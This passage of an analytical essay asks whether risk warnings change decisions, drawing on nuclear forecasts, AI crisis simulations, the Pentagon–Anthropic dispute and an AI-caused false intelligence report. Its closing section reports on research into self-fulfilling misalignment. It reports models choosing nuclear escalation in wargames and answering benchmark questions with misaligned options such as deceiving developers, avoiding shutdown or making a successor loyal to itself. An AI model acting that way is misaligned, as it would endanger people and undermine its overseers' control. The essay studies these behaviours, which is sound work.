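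The two accounts overlap more than their authors suggest. Some Soviet commanders took military precautions, but even the Board found it hard to judge how frightened they were, and US intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation that would normally precede an attack on NATO. Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that RYAN itself triggered those precautions, since the system was unfinished and Soviet forces routinely watched NATO exercises. That evidence is less conclusive about what a few sick and elderly leaders privately feared. The Stasi files also refer to unresolved problems with computers and software, which casts doubt on whether the scoring model ever worked well.

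Later files show that the programme depended little on the danger it was supposed to detect. The KGB expanded it in 1984, creating a special division with 300 posts, and continued to circulate monthly summaries until April 1989. Under a heading about signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack, a September 1987 summary covered NATO's plans to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

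## Nuclear warnings that may have prevented what they predicted

Estimates of Soviet strength often gave American leaders a reason to build more weapons. Three other nuclear warnings gave reasons for restraint, and nothing they warned of has happened. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that up to 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons. In 1983 scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could freeze whole continents. In 2022 US intelligence agencies warned that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Because of the preparedness paradox, a good outcome could mean either that a warning worked or that it exaggerated the danger. Better evidence would show who read the warning, how they responded and what they would have done without it.

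### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear states

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when Kennedy told the public that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the forecast to a secret memo that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, and thought many more could follow as costs fell.

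Kennedy's forecast was conditional on there being no test ban treaty, and he used it to argue for a treaty he already wanted. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), a reporter raised the years of failed talks on banning nuclear tests. Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening* summarises his reply that without an agreement there might be 10 nuclear countries by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. McNamara's memo also compared the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban.

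The memo also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. These are its estimates for nine of the countries, with what happened later:

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built an undeclared arsenal |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Abandoned its programme |
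| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Abandoned its programme |

According to Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Kennedy did not hint in public at these differences in motivation, which greatly affect the total. Four countries already had nuclear weapons, and McNamara rated the motivation of four more as moderate or higher. Adding India and Japan, whose decisions he thought would depend on China, brings the total to ten, close to today's nine. Counting every country in the memo's table, regardless of motivation, gives 22, which is within Kennedy's range.

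### Whether the warning slowed the spread

Lavoy credits American policy with considerably slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Washington also proposed a shared NATO nuclear force, partly so that West Germany would not want its own. But warnings about the spread could also have started a war, because some officials were alarmed enough to consider attacking China's nuclear facilities, possibly together with the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the idea.

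The policy of seeking a test ban predated the forecast. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the three powers suspended testing from 1958 to 1961 while they negotiated. Public alarm about radioactive fallout gave Kennedy another reason to sign. He conceded that the treaty could not "wholly prevent the spread of nuclear arms".

A later, secret warning came with a much longer list of remedies. After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, President Johnson sought advice from the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's former deputy. The committee reported in January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a chain reaction of similar decisions elsewhere. It recommended seeking a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, offering India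 protection in exchange for a promise not to build them, and preparing economic penalties severe enough to make a country reverse a decision to build them. These recommendations followed the approach of an internal memo from the previous November, Rostow's *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), which urged officials to find out what drove each government's decision about nuclear weapons and act on that directly.

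In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Almost every country has since joined.

The treaty matches the committee's first recommendation, but Ireland had already proposed such an agreement in 1958, and the United Nations had endorsed it in 1961. The committee also said that work on a treaty should not wait for a decision about the shared NATO force. It did wait, because Moscow would not accept a treaty that left room for West German access to nuclear weapons, and Washington dropped the shared force only in 1966. The committee's warning probably strengthened the treaty's supporters within the government, but it did not quickly change policy.

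Yusuf offers a simpler reason why there are fewer nuclear states than predicted: the forecasts were too pessimistic from the start. Most forecasters failed to separate a country's ability to build a bomb from its desire for one. If every country they ever considered a leading suspect had built nuclear weapons, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. In January 1966, US intelligence agencies secretly judged India to be the only country likely to build a bomb in the next several years. This was two years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain why the estimate was so much lower than those of 1963.

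*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) disputes the idea that nuclear weapons spread naturally unless someone stops them. By Pelopidas's count, 28 states gave up their nuclear ambitions and only ten fulfilled them, while most of the world never tried. Egypt abandoned its programme in the early 1970s, when Israel's was better known than it had been at the start, which is the opposite of what a chain reaction would produce. Pelopidas notes that experts expect their public warnings to work as a "self-denying prophecy". If they also assume that the weapons would otherwise have spread, they will credit past policies whenever the spread is slow and have no way to discover that a forecast was wrong.

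A 1985 US intelligence memorandum, which Lavoy quotes, gave some support to both sides. It found that developing countries had weaker motives for seeking the bomb than analysts once thought. It also found that the costs of seeking it had risen, partly because the superpowers and other nuclear suppliers had joined forces against the bomb's spread.

The two explanations fit different countries. Canada and Italy had little interest in a bomb in 1963, so nobody needed to stop them. American protection and pressure, and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are more likely to have mattered in West Germany, where interest was stronger. Kennedy predicted 15 or 20 nuclear countries by 1975 unless all tests were banned. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and India tested its device underground in 1974. A complete ban has never come into force, yet there were only about seven nuclear countries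 by 1975, which is evidence that his forecast was too high. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which his forecast did not include, may explain some of the difference, but probably less than his mistake of counting countries that did not want the bomb.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, *Science* published a study by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They calculated how the climate would change if nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Burning buildings and fuel would send up large amounts of sooty smoke, which would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere and leave the ground dark and cold. Smoke that rose above the rain clouds could stay there for months.

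In their main case, a war with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, temperatures in continental interiors fell by about 35°C, to around −23°C. They also found that as little as 100 megatons dropped on major cities might cause freezing temperatures in summer. The model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth that oceans supply to nearby land.

Better models reduced the estimated cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the original apocalyptic conclusions were now extremely improbable. Their three-dimensional model suggested typical summer cooling of roughly 5 to 15°C in the northern middle latitudes, still enough to ruin harvests. In 1990 the original team put the average cooling over land at 10 to 20°C. Scientists have since revised some of the figures upwards again. In 2007 Alan Robock and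 colleagues found that a large war could cool the planet by an average of 7 or 8°C and that much of the cooling would last for years. The largest uncertainty is how much smoke the fires would produce and how high it would rise, which nobody can test at full scale.

Sagan worked hard to publicize the warning from the start. Before the paper appeared, he described its findings in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of American households received with their Sunday newspapers. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he argued that the world should cut its arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads at the time.

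Leaders on both sides knew of the nuclear winter theory. In a February 1985 newspaper interview, President Reagan recalled that a volcanic eruption had once caused snow in July, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. In 2000, former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 weapons in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles in 1987 and to make deep cuts in long-range weapons in 1991.

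This is good evidence that both men had taken in the warning, but neither named a decision it had changed. Reagan had said in 1982, a year before the study appeared, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Gorbachev had an ailing economy to rescue, and the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 showed him how hard it was to deal with radioactive contamination even in peacetime. His remark about nuclear winter also came long after the events, when he had reason to present his policy as a moral choice.

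The timing also does little to show whether the study had an effect. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for about three years after the study, while the American one had been shrinking, with interruptions, since 1967. According to Yusuf, arms control regained momentum after 1986. By then scientists no longer accepted the most alarming temperature estimates, so if warnings of nuclear winter did influence the agreements, they may have done so through outdated figures.

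The terms of the agreements do not clearly reflect the theory. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, several times Sagan's limit for the whole world. Neither treaty restricted attacks on cities, although burning cities were the main source of smoke in the theory. In 1985 the Pentagon had told Congress that nuclear winter was a real possibility, but that it strengthened the case for policies the administration was already pursuing, including missile defence.

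### The chance of Russian nuclear use in 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian forces were advancing on the Russian-occupied city of Kherson. US intelligence agencies secretly estimated that if the Ukrainians surrounded the Russian troops there, there was a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported this figure, and *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses it as evidence that such estimates influence leaders.

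The estimate reached President Biden in an intelligence briefing. In October he spoke of a possible nuclear "Armageddon", and American officials began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Russian counterpart, and in November CIA director William Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Turkey. Kwong and colleagues say that the fear of nuclear war "apparently sparked" the campaign. But Putin's public nuclear threats had also given Washington reason to worry, and US officials had already begun issuing warnings in September.

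Early in 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, acknowledged that fear of escalation had also contributed to American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range missiles. He said that even if the chance of nuclear use only "went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious. This is unusually direct testimony that a leader's judgement of a probability influenced a decision, although Blinken was defending a policy that critics had called too timid. If Moscow understood this reasoning, it had an incentive to make nuclear threats even if it did not mean them.

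Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but this is almost no evidence for or against the 50% estimate. The estimate applied only if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops, who withdrew across the river in November before that could happen. Even if they had been trapped and Russia had still not used a nuclear weapon, the evidence would have been weak, because someone who had thought 50% and 5% equally plausible would then have favoured the lower figure by only about two to one.

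The American warnings may have deterred Putin, or he may never have intended to use a nuclear weapon. The orderly retreat may also have removed his reason to use one. The United States eventually gave Ukraine longer-range missiles and in November 2024 allowed it to fire them into Russia, which again did not respond with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would usually go unused whether the risk was 5% or 15%.

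A public forecast from earlier in the war looks far more reassuring. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports estimates from 13 experienced forecasters recruited by Metaculus, a prediction website. As of 24 March, their median probability of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia before the end of 2022 was 0.35%. They defined such a war as each country launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies.

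The 0.35% and the 50% are answers to different questions, and both could have been reasonable. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Ukraine had a 10% chance of surrounding the troops, and a Russian nuclear strike had a 5% chance of leading to full-scale war, the 50% estimate would imply a 5% chance of Russian nuclear use at Kherson and a 0.25% chance of full-scale war by that route. The Metaculus forecasters actually considered an accident or false alarm the most likely cause of a full-scale war. They put the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone outside Russia during the year at 2%.

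Forecasts of nuclear risk can differ enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. According to Kwong and colleagues, their estimates ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, so the highest was about four million times the lowest.

In 2024 Kwong and colleagues investigated such disagreements in three workshops with 36 participants, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries. Unlike the 2024 survey of nuclear specialists, the workshops used specific crises, all set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would pass each of six thresholds, from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert and regional nuclear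 use, to a nuclear attack on a US state.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, small disagreements about each step become large disagreements about the result. If someone puts the chance of passing each threshold at 50%, the chance of passing all six is about 1.6%. At 20% for each threshold, it is about 0.006%, roughly 240 times lower. Participants could also add routes that skipped a threshold. Kwong and colleagues found extraordinary uncertainty in the results and attributed it mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate. They concluded that forecasts are still useful for identifying these disagreements and choosing precautions, such as discouraging countries from putting their nuclear forces on alert.

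### Warnings tied to a named action

A warning's influence is easier to establish when it concerns a particular decision that someone can stop. By early 1975 US officials had secretly concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing nuclear weapons and could have them within about ten years. South Korea was buying a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. US officials told the South Koreans that the purchase would endanger their wider relationship with the United States and the loans for their power reactors, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled it. Without that pressure South Korea would probably have obtained the plant, though it might still not have built a bomb.

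In the South Korean case, as with the committee's advice to Johnson and, in part, the response to the 2022 estimate, officials could connect the danger to an action they could take. Sagan's limit on warheads was also a specific proposal, but it required both superpowers to give up most of their weapons, and neither adopted it. Officials could not tell from Kennedy's total of 15 to 25 countries which ones needed attention.

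This pattern may partly reflect what historians can find. A cancelled contract leaves records in several capitals, but a leader may become slightly less willing to risk war without leaving any record of it. Warnings of nuclear winter could have changed how Reagan and Gorbachev thought about war without changing the wording of any treaty.

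## Simulated crises with AI and what armed forces did

American officials could stop South Korea's plutonium plant because they were warning about a purchase that Seoul could cancel. Since 2024, researchers have published warnings about a similarly definite choice: whether armed forces should let language models take part in military decisions. They have models lead invented countries through a crisis, or ask them what a real country should do, and count how often the models choose force. Over the same years, governments have made promises about AI in nuclear command and adopted models from the companies whose models were used in the simulations. Comparing the dates shows which of these decisions the research could have influenced.

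### Language models as national leaders

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed when the scenario did.

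In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a longer game, *AI Arms and Influence*, together with its code and results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that Payne described in words, without numbers or ranks.

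Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, once for each side. The table shows the share of those 14 times that the model reached each level.

| Level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
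| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but Payne's program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent accidents, and this twice changed a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had described its intended strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". One deliberate choice in 42 is compatible with an underlying rate from well under 1% to about 13%.

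A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate, and began only once a game had reached the nuclear levels. In a real crisis, a garbled order might equally produce a weaker action than the leader wanted. The objection is fair and makes the figures for nuclear use less reliable, but it has little bearing on Payne's most striking result, which concerns what the models chose freely. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model picked any of them in any game, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move they chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all moves.

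Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves for which Payne could observe a response.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games and lost every game against the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne set deadlines only in particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious.

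### Advice to real countries

Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the company Alexandr Wang led when he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy". In their public benchmark, a model responds to each scenario in a single turn, without an opponent. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme and starting one's own. The team varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models each answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

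In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

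GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and part of the large difference between its results comes from how they were counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games, still well below GPT-5.2's 64%. The design of Payne's game probably explains most of the remaining difference, since a player faces an opponent that keeps escalating and one side has to win.

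The answers in the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek that figure was 42%. An officer who asked DeepSeek once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The country being advised affected the rate of nuclear options more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31% when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. The sentences that added pressure changed no model's rate by more than about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use.

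A model's caution on one kind of question did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The answer format may partly explain the refusals. When the team reran a few arms control prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Payne's ladder may have hidden a similar tendency in his models by offering only outright concessions.

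### From a game to a real crisis

Games like these are good for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour, such as a deadline or a different flag. Before buying a model, a defence ministry can test it under time pressure, repeat each question and reject it if its answers vary too much.

The games cannot be used to estimate the probability of war, because that also depends on how often serious crises occur, how often officials consult a model during one, and how often leaders follow its recommendations. The simulations test only what particular versions of particular models recommend, and newer models soon replace them. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so nobody can tell from these results whether a model is more likely to escalate than the official it would advise. Models may escalate partly because their training data includes stories and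 forecasts about war and AI.

A model's refusal to concede in a game may also mean little. The model isn't harmed by losing territory or by a nuclear exchange, whereas human leaders who face a nuclear war have their own lives and families to think of. Payne himself recommends such simulations only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

### Promises of human control

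In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Rivera's and Lamparth's teams had published earlier that year, so their work could have influenced the statement, which cites no study. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* credits the statement to unofficial talks on AI risk between American and Chinese experts. Research could plausibly reach leaders through such talks, but showing that any simulation did so would require the participants' notes.

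The United States had already made its half of the promise in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, which committed it to keeping a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI had recommended in its public report that the United States openly affirm this policy and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Members of Congress cited that recommendation in 2023 when they introduced a bill to bar federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

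The bill did not pass, but the 2024 statement closely matches the commission's remedy, at least for China. This is some evidence of influence but not proof, because the commission was asking the government to confirm what it already did. The commission also based its case on expert judgement and had no simulation of models in a crisis to draw on.

Congress returned to the subject in the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the United States and Russia did not support. Neither text relies on a published risk model.

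According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form by 2026 that humans would stay in control, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nine, if necessary through separate national declarations. A government that never meant to hand the decision to a machine gives up little by making this promise. The promise also covers only the final decision, so states can still use AI in preparing the warnings, assessments and lists of options that a leader receives beforehand.

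General concern about AI and nuclear war has clearly reached officials. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the subject has come up at the UN, at several US-China summits and in Congress, and has been used to argue for limits on frontier AI in states such as California. Films, novels and decades of writing about false alarms could have caused the same concern, so it is weak evidence that any one study had influence.

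### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US armed forces "AI-first". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that under the strategy AI is to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and that a separate initiative is to turn intelligence into military capability faster. In the same order, Hegseth judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

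Hegseth compared two risks without putting a figure on either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six more months of testing would cut the chance of a grave AI error from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of losing a war from 1% to 1.2%. The delay would be worthwhile unless losing the war were more than ten times as bad as the error. Hegseth gave no such estimates, so other people can dispute only his conclusion. A risk model could supply estimates for them to dispute as well.

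Payne's study came out a month after the strategy, so it cannot have shaped it, and it did not visibly slow the adoption that followed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a department-wide AI portal that already offered Gemini. Offering staff a general-purpose chatbot is very different from asking it about nuclear strikes, so an official could have taken Payne's results seriously and still approved the portal. But two of the three companies whose models had used nuclear weapons in most of his games now supplied it. The third, Anthropic, was in a legal fight with the Pentagon unrelated to simulations.

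### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January instructions required AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to trace what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

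Amodei said he objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI systems are not reliable enough for them. This is a judgement about risk, but it barely counts as a risk model because it is a company's own and gives no probability. The objection to surveillance concerned civil liberties and would apply even to a system that worked perfectly.

Both sides could appeal to Chauncey Starr's rule about specialists and society. Anthropic was the specialist, and tests could check its claim about reliability. The Pentagon could answer that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how much unreliability is tolerable in a weapon. In the court case, however, a majority of the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*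 (2026). They did not have to decide whether an autonomous weapon running on Claude would be safe.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation remains in force in the meantime. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

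Anthropic's refusal had a more traceable effect on military AI than any of the simulations. Within days, it led the government to order a leading model removed from the Pentagon's systems. But the government did this to get rid of a supplier that set conditions, and other companies' models remained available. If the refusal was meant to keep unreliable AI out of autonomous weapons, it could succeed only if competitors also refused or no other model was good enough.

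### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US armed forces claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

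According to Schuler, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding.

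As with the KGB's reports from London, the recipients could not tell from reading the report that it was weak. The American analyst, however, apparently believed it.

None of the simulations covered a crisis that began this way. Their models acted as leaders or leaders' advisers, whereas here a model gave people a false fact. The promises of human control would not have applied, because nobody was considering a nuclear launch and humans made every decision. Human checking eventually stopped the operation, but only after other people had launched aircraft because of the report.

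Politicians reacted within four days. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. No simulation is known to have prompted a comparable demand from Congress.

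There is less evidence of a change in practice. CNN reported in September, months after the aborted boarding, that military and intelligence organisations were still using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produced. The Pentagon also expanded its AI portal during those months, although the officials who approved the expansion may not have known about the ship. Individual units may have tightened their checks without announcing it. On the public evidence, the incident did more than the simulations to make politicians ask questions, but neither led to a common rule for checking AI-generated intelligence.

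Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the industry, politicians and the press were too absorbed by the idea of rogue AI ending humanity to pay attention. Khlaaf and Myers West object to extinction warnings on similar grounds. The senators' letter is evidence against the strongest version of Biddle's complaint. Secrecy explains the lack of reform at least as well, because for several months almost nobody outside the armed forces could have demanded any.

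### The choices put before a leader

Better checking would have prevented the mistake about the ship, but it would not remove the danger that Slovic and Lin (2026) describe in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that AI can push leaders towards nuclear use even when all its information is accurate, because it gives more information, faster, to people who already struggle to grasp what nuclear war would mean. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

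Slovic and Lin's evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

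The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked moderate next to the larger one. Slovic and Lin stress that all participants had received explicit casualty figures, so false information did not contribute to the result.

A model that proposes a nuclear threat in 8–22% of the benchmark's crises could influence a decision even if leaders always reject the threat, because its presence on the list of options may make a large conventional attack seem restrained. Limiting which options a model may suggest, or requiring officers to draw up their own list first, might prevent this, but an instruction to keep humans in control would not.

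The survey's results may not apply to a real leader using AI. No AI took part, and the participants were members of the public with no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. Researchers could come closer to real conditions by giving officers the same crisis with two lists of options, one drawn up by staff and one by a language model, and comparing their choices.

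## AI systems trained on forecasts about AI

The language models in the simulated crises were trained on published text, which includes books on nuclear strategy and predictions of AI catastrophe. A warning about AI can therefore affect the systems it describes through their training data, without first persuading an official or an investor. Nuclear forecasts could affect nuclear weapons only through people's decisions.

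Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for cases where a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI systems that behave badly. This fits Kopec's definition of a self-fulfilling prediction, since publishing the prediction makes the predicted behaviour more likely. It doesn't fit Harel's definition, which requires a person to believe the forecast, because training can have this effect even if nobody does.

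### From publication to behaviour

In pretraining, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains a model to predict how each passage continues. A model that learns to continue stories about rogue AI also learns what an AI tends to do in such stories. In post-training, the developer rewards the answers and actions it prefers. When a user later gives the model a task unlike anything in post-training, the model may fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

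The developer can intervene at each stage by filtering out some of the text, adding text about AI behaving well, making post-training cover more kinds of situations, and testing the model before release. A forecaster controls only whether and how to publish the forecast.

### Experiments with the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of this effect. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents about AI or sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, roughly 9% of the total. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in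 one model's documents and well in the other's.

Each model then answered 4,174 two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One question, taken from "AI 2027", was whether the model would try to make its successor loyal to itself, as an AI called Agent-4 does in that scenario.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions based on articles | Misaligned answers, questions based on textbooks |
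|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The 51% is close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce, so it does not show that the model consistently chose harm. Adding bad examples did not change the results on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The filtered model is better evidence of the effect of real warnings, because its training left out text that people had actually published. But the filter removed novels, news and technical papers together, so the result does not show how much forecasts contributed.

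Much of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. After post-training, the model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has learned to recognise. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

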